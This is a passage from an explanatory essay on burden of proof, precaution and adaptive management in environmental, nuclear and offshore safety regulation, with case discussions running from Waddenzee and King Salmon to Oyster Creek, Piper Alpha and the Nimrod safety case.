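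*Waddenzee* also departs from the formula because the authority may not consider *B* when it first decides whether to approve a project, so a hospital and a car park face the same test. The project's value becomes relevant only if the government uses the exception for overriding public interest. For habitats in danger of disappearing, such as the limestone at Lough Corrib, the government may base that exception only on human health, public safety or major environmental benefits, unless it first obtains an opinion from the European Commission.

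### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the decision-maker knows *p*, which is seldom true of a new technology. Suppose *H* is 99 times *B*, so the ceiling is 1%. One team of experts puts the chance of harm at 0.1% and another at 5%. The decision-maker could trust the more optimistic team and permit the activity, or average the two estimates and refuse. The formula does not help with that choice. If the law makes the applicant prove that the risk is below 1%, the applicant loses until somebody resolves the disagreement.

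A well-supported estimate and a guess can also be the same number. A 5% risk estimate based on decades of records will probably stay near 5% after another year of research, whereas a 5% guess about a new chemical could easily become 0.1% or 40%. The formula treats the two alike, although there is much more to gain from studying the new chemical.

The formula compares permitting with refusing and ignores the option of waiting. Suppose a harmless activity would bring 10 units of benefit, a harmful one would cause a net loss of 100, and the chance of harm is 5%. The highest chance of harm the formula accepts is 10/110, about 9%, so the formula favours permitting the activity. The expected gain is 0.95 × 10 minus 0.05 × 100, or 4.5 units. Now suppose a reliable test would settle the question, with a loss of 1 unit from testing and delay. The decision-maker could then permit the activity only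 if it passed, for an expected gain of 0.95 × 10 minus 1, or 8.5 units. Waiting for the test is therefore better than permitting the activity now, although permitting it now is better than a final refusal, which has a gain of zero.

Waiting is most valuable when the damage would be irreversible. If a factory can stop a discharge at the first sign of trouble and the river soon recovers, the company can start work and learn as it goes. That approach doesn't work for limestone pavement, because damage to it is permanent. The value of waiting also depends on whether research can answer the question. If the research would take twenty years or could never settle it, postponing the decision is much the same as refusing.

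Irreversible losses are also hard to value. The loss from destroying a habitat includes its value to people not yet born, and reasonable people could disagree about *H* by a factor of a hundred. If someone treats the loss as infinite, the ceiling falls to zero and the formula becomes the zero-risk rule that the court rejected in *Pfizer*.

Finally, the formula adds up losses regardless of who bears them. In the Wadden Sea, the fishing industry would lose income if a permit were wrongly refused, while a wrongful approval would harm the birds and the people who value them. A legislature might reasonably require stronger proof when the people at risk get nothing from the activity and have not agreed to it. It could give *H* extra weight, or keep the standard the same and make the developer compensate those people.

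### Why courts seldom give percentages

Courts and regulators mostly express these standards in words. The table compares four of them, including the "reasonable assurance" that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires before it licenses a reactor.

| Standard | Where it applies | What the applicant must show | If the applicant falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of probabilities | South Australia's environment court, in the tuna farm case | The project is more likely than not to meet the sustainability requirement | The court refuses consent |
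| Reasonable assurance | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Good grounds for confidence that the reactor will adequately protect the public | The commission does not grant the licence |
| Negligible threat | Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, once the *Telstra* conditions are met | The threat is absent or negligible | The court assumes the damage will happen and weighs it against the benefits |
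| No reasonable scientific doubt | National authorities under the EU Habitats Directive | The project will not harm the integrity of the protected site | The authority refuses, unless the public-interest exception applies |

Of the four standards, only the balance of probabilities corresponds to an obvious numerical threshold. The other three cannot be ranked by strictness alone, because the consequences of failing to meet them differ.

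One reason to avoid percentages is that courts often have no reliable probability to compare with them. In *Pfizer*, the scientific committee said the data for a full assessment did not exist. A rule that required less than a 1% chance of resistance would have forced both sides to invent numbers, and the judges would have had little basis for choosing between the numbers.

Judges may also think that someone else should set the figure. As the formula shows, setting any ceiling on risk requires a judgement about how much worse one mistake is than the other. In *Pfizer*, the court left that judgement to the political institutions, and in the *Benzene* case Justice Stevens largely left it to the agency. The right ceiling also varies with the project, so a single percentage for "reasonable doubt" would be too strict for some activities and too lax for others. A verbal standard lets the judge adjust.

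Because "no reasonable scientific doubt" is flexible, two officials can apply it differently, one treating a 1% risk as the limit and the other 10%, and neither the developer nor the objectors will find out. Stating a number gives the losing side something specific to challenge. Winters (2013) argues that American courts find numerical estimates of risk appealing. Courts encounter these estimates when reviewing an agency's risk assessment and when deciding whether a claimant's added risk is more than speculation.

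An agency or legislature can set a numerical risk threshold better than a court can, because it can gather evidence on a whole class of activities and revise the figure later. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted such a threshold after the *Benzene* case. A statute can also set a percentage for a new chemical or AI model, but without a record of exposure like benzene's, the applicant may have no sound way to show that the risk is below it.

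## What tribunals do when safety is only partly shown

A tribunal that is only partly convinced can do more than approve or refuse. With the factory and its poorly studied chemical, the tribunal can refuse for now and let the company return with better tests. It can approve the discharge on fixed conditions, such as installing a filter. It can approve a tenth of the discharge and make the rest depend on what happens to the fish, or allow all of it but order the factory to stop if the chemical reaches a set level downstream. If the factory is already running, the tribunal can give it time to clean up, as the American court did with Reserve Mining.

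Under *adaptive management*, a project proceeds in stages, is monitored, and must change or stop if it reaches preset limits. This can produce evidence that no advance study would provide, but it also lets a company start before it has fully proved its case. Courts have therefore had to decide how much the company must prove before it starts.

### Salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds

New Zealand's leading case is the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Sustain Our Sounds Incorporated v The New Zealand King Salmon Company Limited*. King Salmon wanted nine new farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a group of drowned river valleys. Salmon feed adds nitrogen to the water, mostly through fish waste, and nitrogen feeds algae. The board of inquiry that heard the application accepted that it would be an "ecological disaster" if the Sounds became eutrophic (overloaded with nutrients). All but one of the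 experts thought this unlikely across the Sounds as a whole, though they saw some danger in side bays near the farms.

The evidence had two gaps. There was too little data on existing water quality, and King Salmon had modelled the effect on the water only at its starting feed levels, although it wanted permission for almost double. The board was "somewhat astounded" by the second gap and wrote that adaptive management could not simply fill it. The board still approved four farms, on much tighter conditions than the company first proposed.

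The company must first have an independent person measure the water for a year or two, and it may not put any structure in the water unless the district council approves the resulting report. The farm at Waitata may then use 3,000 tonnes of feed a year, rising in steps of up to 1,000 tonnes to a ceiling of 6,000. It must spend at least three years at each level before moving up, so reaching the ceiling takes at least nine years. The company may increase the feed only if an independent annual report recommends it, a panel of experts reviews the report, and the council approves the increase. If nutrients build up beyond the limits, the company must cut the feed or, in serious cases, remove fish.

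Sustain Our Sounds, a group opposed to the farms, argued that the board could not approve them without being able to assess their effects. King Salmon replied that this demanded near-perfect knowledge. The Supreme Court of New Zealand sided with the company on three farms. The fourth lost its approval in a separate appeal decided the same day, so three of the nine proposed farms survived.

### The test for adaptive management

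Justice Susan Glazebrook, who wrote the judgment, said there must first be enough evidence to give "reasonable assurance" that adaptive management will sufficiently reduce the uncertainty and manage any remaining risk. Unlike in reactor licensing, this assurance is about the management plan. King Salmon had to show that the plan would detect trouble and deal with it in time, not that 6,000 tonnes of feed would be harmless.

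The modelling met this threshold. It indicated that water quality would remain acceptable at the starting levels even with all nine farms, and it probably overestimated nitrogen because it left out natural processes that remove it. The board had never expressly asked whether the threshold was met, but Glazebrook excused this because the answer was clear.

If a project passes the threshold, the decision-maker must still choose between adaptive management and a ban until more is known. That depends on how grave and extensive the risk is, how important the activity is, how uncertain the effects are, and how far the plan will reduce both risk and uncertainty. Glazebrook called the last of these "vital" and judged it by four requirements that the board had taken from earlier cases:

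- good baseline information about the environment
- monitoring that uses suitable indicators
- thresholds that trigger action before the damage goes too far
- effects that people can remedy before they become irreversible

Baseline data matters because without it nobody can tell whether extra nitrogen came from the salmon or from farms on land. Glazebrook would normally expect this data before approval. She accepted a later date here because the company had to supply it before stocking the salmon farms, and because the modelling already gave some reassurance.

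The board also could not yet set numerical limits for water quality, because nutrient levels in the Sounds vary so much naturally. It set objectives in words and left the council and the panel of experts to set the numbers, but it insisted that action start well before the water became eutrophic.

The longer it takes to respond, the lower the threshold must be. Suppose fish start to die when the factory's chemical reaches 10 micrograms per litre, and the level rises by 1 microgram a month. If laboratory results take two months and shutting down takes another, the level will rise by 3 micrograms after it crosses the threshold, so the threshold must be below 7. This calculation requires a rough idea of where the harm begins, which is often what the parties dispute.

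The evidence on reversibility was the weakest part of the case. An independent expert thought nutrient damage might be hard to reverse, while an expert for King Salmon expected the water to recover quickly once the farms closed. The board did not expressly choose between them. Glazebrook inferred that it must have considered the effects reversible, since it had accepted the conditions. That is thin support for a requirement on which the other three depend, because detecting damage early helps little if nobody can undo it. (The staged release of AI models raises the same problem.)

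### What a monitoring programme has to detect

Glazebrook took a warning from *Newcastle & Hunter Valley Speleological Society Inc v Upper Hunter Shire Council* (2010), in which a caving society opposed a limestone quarry in New South Wales. Preston, the *Telstra* judge, approved the quarry on adaptive conditions but wrote, in a passage the Supreme Court of New Zealand quotes, that adaptive management is not a "suck it and see" approach. The goal must be fixed from the start, and only the means of reaching it may change, within defined limits. These requirements also answer the objection that adaptive conditions are too vague to enforce.

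Preston added that monitoring must give statistical confidence in the outcome. Suppose a yearly survey has only a 50% chance of detecting a harmful change. If the surveys are independent, there is a one in eight chance that three in a row will all miss it, and the company could then present three clean reports as proof of safety.

One of the salmon conditions has this weakness. A farm may increase its feed only if enrichment, the build-up of nutrients, is not "statistically significantly more" than in the previous year. A small survey will often find no significant increase even when enrichment has risen, so the company could benefit from weak monitoring. Enrichment could also rise slowly for years without a significant increase in any single year. The consent limits this danger by also requiring the farm to meet fixed environmental standards and independent people to write the reports.

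### Matching the precaution to the threat

The principle of *proportionality* helps a tribunal choose among these options. In *Telstra*, Preston held that precautions should become stricter as the threat becomes more serious or harder to reverse, and as it becomes more uncertain. He also advised keeping a margin for error, for example by letting a project expand only as the uncertainty shrinks.

Glazebrook applied the same reasoning to the risk that remains after all conditions are in place. Even a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species may rule out adaptive management, while a larger risk of milder harm may not. So a tribunal might approve a discharge with a 10% chance of killing one season's fish, but refuse one with a 1% chance of destroying the only population of a species.

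The tribunal can also change the size of the project. In an earlier New Zealand case, a company proposed a large mussel farm in prime habitat for Hector's dolphins. The Environment Court allowed a small farm, after a two-year programme of surveys and research, because any harm from it would be limited and quick to reverse. A Canadian appeal court was also willing to allow a winter snow road through a national park, partly because the project was highly reversible. The court thought adaptive management could counter the "potentially paralysing effects" of precaution on useful projects.

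Courts disagree about how adaptive management fits with the shifted burden of proof from *Telstra*. In the Brown Mountain case, the Victorian judge asked first whether the defendant had shown that the threat was negligible, and then whether adaptive management could address it. Glazebrook read this as allowing adaptive management only for negligible threats, though she suspected the judge had not meant it as a general rule. Such a rule would be odd, since a negligible threat needs little management. The more natural reading is that a company that cannot show the threat is negligible may still get approval if it can show the threat is manageable.

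### Can a company put off the proof indefinitely?

Critics of staged approval mainly object that the company gets to build now and may never supply the missing proof. Preston conceded in the quarry case that people often invoke adaptive management but less often carry it out. Stopping also becomes harder once a company has invested. The salmon board was unsure about the effects on the Sounds beyond 20 years, yet it granted 35-year consents, partly because a 20-year term would have cut the company's return by a quarter. It relied on the council to review the conditions if necessary.

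The courts' most useful safeguard is to count missing evidence against the company. If King Salmon never shows that more feed is safe, the Waitata farm stays at 3,000 tonnes. Proof that 6,000 tonnes is safe can wait indefinitely without much danger, because the company cannot use that amount in the meantime. If the farm could instead expand until the council proved harm, every gap in the monitoring would help the company.

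This safeguard depends on the council doing its job. Sustain Our Sounds doubted that the monitoring and remedies would work in practice. The Supreme Court of New Zealand held that the board had made no legal error by assuming people would implement them properly. That is fair on an appeal limited to questions of law, but it does not show that the council will be willing to order a working farm to remove its fish.

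### Seabed mining and missing information

The Supreme Court of New Zealand was much stricter seven years later, in *Trans-Tasman Resources Limited v Taranaki-Whanganui Conservation Board* (2021). The company wanted to mine iron sand from about 66 square kilometres of seabed off South Taranaki. It would dig up to 50 million tonnes a year, keep about a tenth and return the rest to the sea, creating a plume of sediment.

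A committee of the Environmental Protection Authority refused the company's first application in 2014. The company applied again in 2016. A new four-member committee split evenly, and the chairperson used a casting vote to grant a 35-year approval with conditions. Fishing companies, Māori organisations and environmental groups appealed.

The governing statute requires decision-makers to "favour caution and environmental protection" when information is uncertain or inadequate. It also forbids adaptive management for discharges into the sea. New Zealand's High Court cancelled the approval because it considered the conditions a form of adaptive management, and the Court of Appeal upheld the cancellation for other reasons. All five Supreme Court judges then agreed that the approval was unlawful.

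The majority set out a test in stages. The committee must refuse the project unless it is satisfied that the discharge will cause no material harm, or that conditions will avoid the harm, reduce it until it is no longer material, or repair it within a reasonable time. It weighs the economic benefits against the remaining effects only if the project passes. This reverses the order in *Waddenzee*, where benefits count only after a project has failed.

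Incomplete information did not automatically rule out approval. But according to the Supreme Court of New Zealand's press summary, too little was known about how the mining would affect marine mammals and seabirds for the committee to be satisfied that its conditions would protect them. The committee had tried to fill the gaps by requiring monitoring before mining began, to inform the company's management plans. The data would arrive only after the hearing, and three judges objected that this approach deprived the public of the right to be heard on a fundamental part of the application.

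This is hard to reconcile with the salmon case, where the baseline data also came after the hearing. The stricter statute explains part of the difference. The missing information also seems to have affected different decisions. King Salmon's modelling already supported the first stage, and the baseline data would help to set limits and decide whether to go further. In Taranaki, the committee could not judge whether mining should start at all without the missing information. Glazebrook, who had upheld the salmon consents, would have refused the mining application outright, but the majority sent it back to the committee.

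### The third application

The company later applied under the Fast-track Approvals Act 2024, which is much more favourable to developers. Taranaki Regional Council's *Policy and Planning Committee Agenda* (2025) describes the bar for refusal as very high. An expert panel may generally refuse a project only if, after taking account of possible conditions and changes, the harm is out of proportion to the project's regional or national benefits. This differs from the proportionality test in *Telstra*, which compares precautions with the threat.

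Even so, the panel proposed in February 2026 to refuse. It found a credible risk of harm to Māui dolphins, little penguins and fairy prions (a seabird), according to RNZ's *Mining company withdraws application for fast-track approval to mine Taranaki seabed* (2026). maritimelaw.co.nz's *TTR Iron Sands Fast Track Application declined* reports that the panel did not think the company could reliably avoid the risks to the most vulnerable species. An opponent of the project, in Greenpeace's *Trans-Tasman Resources rejects the Fast Track panel's findings*, quotes the panel as calling evidence on the possible impacts "uncertain, incomplete or inadequate". The company had said the area's vanadium, a metal found in the sand, could add $1 billion a year to the economy.

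The company had two weeks to respond with new evidence, but it withdrew instead. *Seabed miners quit South Taranaki fast-track bid* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reported that the company said the panel had misunderstood its case and that it could not change the panel's mind. The refusal therefore never became final. Still, the project had run into trouble under a law designed to speed up approvals, which suggests that the strictness of the earlier statute was not the project's only problem.

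A company refused for lack of evidence can apply again, as it should be able to if it has learned something new. But each attempt also takes its opponents' time and money. In September 2026, the campaign group Kiwis Against Seabed Mining, which had fought the project for more than a decade, said the company was still waiting for another chance. "We shouldn't have to keep winning the same fight," the group's chairperson complained in its *Seabed mining ban a step closer as Labour confirms support* (2026). The group wants Parliament to ban seabed mining, which the opposition Labour Party now supports. A narrower remedy would be to require a company to show significant new evidence before it can apply again.

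## Nuclear, offshore and industrial operators: proving safety to a regulator

An operator may not start a nuclear reactor in the United States, or run an oil platform in the British North Sea, until a regulator accepts its evidence that doing so is safe enough. The law therefore already puts the burden of proof on the operator, a question that took up much of *Telstra* and *Pulp Mills*. The disputes are about how convincing the proof must be, how much of it can be provided later, and whether anyone is really testing it.

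### Building a reactor before proving it safe

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US regulator may license a reactor to operate only if it finds that the reactor will give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Atomic Energy Commission and its successor from 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), have read the Act as requiring "reasonable assurance" of that protection. The regulator's procedural rules normally place the burden of proof on the applicant.

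The first contested licensing case under the Act led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The company wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Commission's advisory committee of reactor experts was "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's safety. In 1956 the Commission gave the company a provisional construction permit anyway, and three trade unions challenged it.

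After long hearings, the Commission conceded that nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant radioactive material. It found reasonable assurance only that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run there without undue risk. It left the decision on whether the finished reactor was safe until the company applied to operate it, and warned that it would then want more assurance. An appeals court held that the definitive safety finding had to come before construction, but the Supreme Court disagreed.

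Justice William Brennan reasoned that reactor designs were changing quickly and that engineers might solve some of the problems during construction. The company built at its own risk, because the Commission could not consider the money already spent when deciding whether to grant an operating licence. Even with that licence, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

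Justice William O. Douglas wrote in dissent that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Telling officials to ignore the investment does not remove that pressure, because they still know about it. Brennan's point about raising the power in steps is a better answer, because the company must justify each higher level before using it, as with the salmon farm at Waitata.

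The Commission let the reactor start up in 1963. In October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of liquid sodium coolant, and fuel in two of the 105 assemblies partly melted. The zirconium came from a lining that engineers had added late in the design as an extra safety measure. The containment held and nobody was hurt. The reactor ran again from 1970 and closed in 1972.

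The accident supports Douglas less than it seems to. The full safety review before start-up missed the danger from the lining, so a full review before construction would probably have missed it too. Douglas worried mainly that the money already spent would influence the Commission in 1963, and we cannot learn from the accident whether it did.

### How much assurance is reasonable

The Commission has never equated assurance with certainty. In a case brought by the campaigner Ralph Nader, a federal appeals court in Washington quoted the Commission as writing that it did not claim assurance "as an absolute" (D.C. Circuit, 1975). Ruling out certainty still leaves a wide range of possible standards.

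Van Pelt (1976), in *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, rejected one of the strictest standards of proof. A Virginia power company was already excavating for two reactors when geologists identified a fault under the site. The regulations treated a fault as potentially dangerous if, among other things, it had moved in the past 35,000 years. The best evidence came from saprolite, a fragile rock that had formed above and within the fault and that any later movement would have damaged. Investigators found no damage, even under a microscope, and concluded that the fault had not moved for at least 500,000 years.

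A citizens' group argued that reasonable assurance meant proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Judge Van Pelt replied that the regulations would have stated such a standard clearly, and that operating "without undue risk" allows for some risk. He also thought the standard was too heavy a burden because seismic studies are imprecise, much as the Supreme Court later reasoned about psychiatry in *Addington*. But the court added that the saprolite evidence met that standard anyway, so the choice of standard did not affect the result. The court did not decide whether the licensing board was right to equate reasonable assurance with "a clear preponderance of the evidence".

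The company was an imperfect source of evidence. In a separate proceeding, the licensing board found that the company had made several false statements about the fault and imposed a $60,000 penalty, which the company contested.

In August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake about 11 miles away shook the plant harder than its design had assumed. The reactors shut down safely and inspectors found no serious damage. The earthquake came from a different fault, which geologists had not recognised before. Witnesses in the 1970s had testified that they neither knew of nor suspected any dangerous faults in that geological region. The company had therefore met the highest standard of proof in American law on the question before the court, but that question did not cover a larger danger.

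### Oyster Creek and the 95% argument

Opponents of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey later tried to put a number on reasonable assurance. Water had corroded the steel shell around the reactor vessel, and in the late 1980s and early 1990s the owner removed the damp sand beside it and coated the steel. In 2005 the owner applied to run the plant for another 20 years. A group of citizens' organisations argued that the owner had to show with 95% confidence that the shell would stay above its minimum thickness.

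In its 2009 order *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC (License Renewal for Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station)*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused to equate reasonable assurance with "a 95% (or any other percent) confidence level". Reasonable assurance depends on technical judgement about the particular case and on compliance with the regulations. The applicant must show that compliance is more likely than not.

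Suppose the steel must be at least 0.70 inches thick, and the measurements average 0.75 inches with a standard error (the typical error in that average) of 0.04 inches. The average is 1.25 standard errors above the minimum, so the steel is about 89% likely to be thick enough. The owner would not meet a 95% rule, but the Commission could still find reasonable assurance if, say, the coating was sound and the owner would measure again before the steel could thin much further.

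The standard of proof for a nuclear reactor is "more likely than not", and much of the strictness comes from the safety margins built into the regulations. *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a law review article, explains that compliance with the regulations creates a presumption of reasonable assurance of safety, unless someone shows circumstances that cast doubt on it. The presumption is reliable only if the margins are adequate. If the regulations set the minimum thickness of a reactor's shell too low, proof that the shell exceeds it is weak evidence that the reactor is safe.

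The citizens' groups tried to make this argument. A 2007 study that the NRC commissioned from Sandia National Laboratories used a less favourable assumption about the shell's strength than the manufacturer's 1991 calculation. The groups argued that the required average thickness should rise by more than a tenth of an inch. The licensing board would not hear the argument, because the manufacturer's assumption was not new information and the groups could have challenged it earlier.

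An applicant in these hearings bears the legal burden on issues the board admits, but to get an issue admitted, objectors must raise it on time and support it with facts or expert opinion. At Oyster Creek, the board divided one objection into seven parts and admitted only the part about how often the owner would measure the shell. Once the record closes, anyone who wants to reopen it faces "a very heavy burden", according to the Third Circuit's *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). When a 2008 inspection found a rust stain and blistered coating, the objecting groups therefore had to show a significant safety issue. They failed, although one commissioner would have admitted the inspection report.

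The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the renewal because it would not "second-guess technical decisions". It did not rule on the 95% argument. Hearings need deadlines so that they end, but here the deadlines kept out a serious question about the safety margin.

The groups did gain more monitoring. The original application included no further ultrasonic measurements of the corroded area. After they objected, the owner promised one set, then measurements throughout the renewal period, then extra ones in the early years. The board dismissed the original objection because the owner had given the groups much of what they wanted.

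### Faster licensing in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The Act itself requires adequate protection, so the NRC cannot remove that requirement. The changes so far mostly affect how an applicant can meet its burden and how much time is available to test the evidence.

Since 25 November 2026, an applicant can rely on an earlier authorisation of the same design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. The applicant must still explain how that authorisation satisfies the NRC's own rules and address any changes to the design, site or safety assumptions. The executive order aimed to focus reviewers on new risks rather than those the other departments had addressed. That saves work if the earlier review was thorough, but a mistake in it could now go uncorrected in both approvals. Hogan Lovells'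 *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes another change, an optional set of licensing rules for a wider range of reactor technologies, in force since April 2026.

Contested hearings will also be shorter. Most should finish in about a year and the simplest in about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will start soon after the board admits an objection, without waiting for the NRC's staff to finish their technical review. The applicant must still meet the same standard, but objectors will have less time to find problems and may have to argue before they can read the staff's conclusions. At Oyster Creek, some of the most important evidence appeared years after the first objection. The law firm Morgan Lewis expects the shorter deadlines to require more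 work early in a case, according to its blog, *Up & Atom*.

In November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the work of its advisory committee on reactor safeguards, which had doubted the Lake Erie reactor. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that under a new rule the committee will concentrate on safety-significant issues, such as those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. Brennan had listed the committee's full investigation and public report among the reasons to trust the Commission with a reactor whose safety was only partly proved. The new rule is sensible for a tenth copy of a familiar design, but it is riskier if officials misjudge what counts as novel, because part of the committee's job was to notice what they had missed.

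The NRC proposed a broader overhaul of its reactor rules in September 2026, according to Newsroom America.

### What is "reasonably practicable"

British law usually requires operators to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The classic explanation of the phrase comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner's widow sued after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed her husband. The mining statute required secure roadways unless the mine's owner showed that avoiding the failure was not reasonably practicable. The Coal Board argued that supporting every roadway would cost too much. The widow won in the Court of Appeal because the Board had not proved its defence.

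Lord Justice Asquith said that, before any accident, the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would require a precaution if it cost less than the harm it prevented. Under *Edwards*, the employer must often spend more than that. Suppose a guard on a machine would remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a death for 20 years. That prevents 0.02 deaths on average, which is worth £40,000 if we value preventing a death at £2 million. If the employer treats costs above three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, it would have to fit the guard at any cost up to £120,000. The courts have never fixed a multiple, so an employer and a regulator who agree on the risk can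 still disagree about whether the guard is required.

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applies this standard to employers generally, and breaching it is a crime. In criminal law, the prosecution normally has to disprove a defence, but section 40 requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because employers choose to run their businesses and know best what precautions they could have taken.

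In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, explained what the prosecution has to prove. Shaun Riley, a worker, died when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and buried him under its load. The companies prosecuted over his death complained that the prosecutors had not specified what they had done wrong. Lord Hope held that prosecutors need only prove that the employer exposed someone to a material risk, rather than a trivial or fanciful one. The employer must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it did everything reasonably practicable. An accident will often be enough evidence of the risk.

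As in *Telstra*, proof of a real risk shifts the burden, but an employer who then fails to meet it is guilty of an offence. Section 40 usually matters only after something has gone wrong. An employer who expects that it must prove its precautions in court has a reason to record them, but no one has to read the records before work starts.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

A safety case makes the operator set out its reasoning in advance. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They reached the North Sea only after the worst disaster in offshore oil history.

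On 6 July 1988, a day crew on the Piper Alpha platform removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and fitted a temporary cover over the opening. The night crew did not know this. When another pump failed, they tried to start the one without its valve. Flammable liquid escaped and exploded, and gas from pipelines connected to other platforms fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 men.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the explosion, but Cullen found that the inspections were too superficial to test how well the company managed safety. The detailed rules specified what equipment companies had to have, so a platform could comply with many of them even if its day and night crews failed to tell each other about a missing valve.

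Cullen recommended that each operator identify its major hazards, show how it controlled them, and submit the argument to the regulator. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations and moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. Under regulations made in 1992, an operator may not run an installation unless the regulator has accepted its safety case. Operators of existing platforms had until November 1995 to comply.

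The change partly reverses the burden of proof and partly introduces a different kind of rule. Under detailed rules, an inspector checks the platform against a list, whereas a safety case regime requires the operator to work out what could go wrong on its own platform, which it knows better than any inspector does. Cullen thought the main purpose was for the company to satisfy itself that its operations were safe, with the regulator as a check. That is a good reason to make the operator write the case, but it is also the weak point, because a company that already believes it is safe may not look very hard for hazards.

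### One Australian gas project, two burdens

Australia has a similar regime for the environmental effects of offshore drilling. A company must submit an environment plan to the regulator, NOPSEMA, which may accept it only if "reasonably satisfied" that it meets several criteria. For instance, the plan must reduce impacts to as low as reasonably practicable, and the company must have consulted people whose interests the project may affect. Two lawsuits over Santos's Barossa gas project, north of the Tiwi Islands, had opposite results, largely because the challengers had to prove different things.

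In *Santos v Tipakalippa* (2022), Dennis Tipakalippa, an elder of the Munupi clan, challenged NOPSEMA's acceptance of a drilling plan because Santos had not consulted him or his clan about the sea country to which they have a traditional connection. The Full Federal Court held that this connection was an interest the regulations covered, so Santos had to consult them. Without that consultation, NOPSEMA could not lawfully have been satisfied that the plan met the criteria, so its acceptance of the plan was invalid. Tipakalippa had to show only that Santos had left out something NOPSEMA had to be satisfied about, not that drilling would cause harm. Santos consulted again, and NOPSEMA accepted a new drilling plan in December 2023.

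*Munkara v Santos* (2024) concerned the project's pipeline, for which NOPSEMA had accepted a plan in 2020. Simon Munkara and two other Tiwi Islanders argued that Santos had to submit a revised plan because the pipeline posed significant new risks to cultural heritage. They said it could damage archaeological sites on the sea floor and disturb ancestral beings. Because the plan was already in force, they had to prove on the balance of probabilities that such risks existed.

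The applicants lost. Justice Charlesworth found only a negligible chance that the pipeline would affect archaeological objects. She also found that the evidence did not establish that Tiwi people broadly shared the beliefs the claim relied on. She gave no weight to a cultural mapping exercise by one of the applicants' experts because she thought it lacked integrity. The court later ordered the Environmental Defenders Office, which had represented the applicants, to pay Santos about A$9 million in costs.

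The burden of proof may not have decided *Munkara*, since the judge disbelieved key evidence rather than finding the evidence evenly balanced. But the two cases show that a gap in the evidence counts against the company until a regulator lawfully accepts its plan, and after that counts against whoever wants to stop the work, as it did when the Oyster Creek groups tried to reopen the record. Companies need some protection like this, because they could hardly finance a pipeline if any new allegation suspended their permission. It is fair only if the first review was thorough and the company has to report new dangers it discovers.

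### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped and reached a very hot air duct near one of the tanks. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

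The Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in its 2009 report. The people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm that belief. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to the Ministry. The Ministry's project team failed to check the work properly, and QinetiQ, its independent adviser, signed it off without adequate scrutiny.

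The assumption was also statistically weak. By the same reasoning as with the 300 harmless trials, 300,000 flight hours without a fatal fire show with 95% confidence only that such fires happen less than about once in 100,000 hours. Engineers had also added the dangerous duct and the air-to-air refuelling system after the Nimrod's original design, so flights before those changes provided little evidence about the risk they created.

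The manufacturer had to argue that the aircraft was safe, the customer had to accept the argument, and an adviser had to review it, but none of them seriously tried to find out whether the aircraft was unsafe. A burden of proof has little effect if the decision-maker is already convinced, and the Ministry both needed the aircraft in the air and decided whether it was fit to fly. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely confirm a decision, and they worry that the AI industry could make the same mistake.

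Haddon-Cave still thought safety cases were worth having if people wrote them differently. He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. He also wanted people who knew and operated the aircraft to be closely involved, whereas the Ministry had contracted out much of the thinking. He proposed the name "risk case" so that authors would start by looking for danger instead of trying to demonstrate safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry reviewed and rejected risk cases. A new name would probably not have helped much by itself, since an author can fill in a risk case as mechanically as a safety case. His recommendation of an independent airworthiness regulator did more to address the problem, and in 2010 the Ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority to oversee the teams that run its aircraft.

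## Whether putting the burden on producers improves decisions

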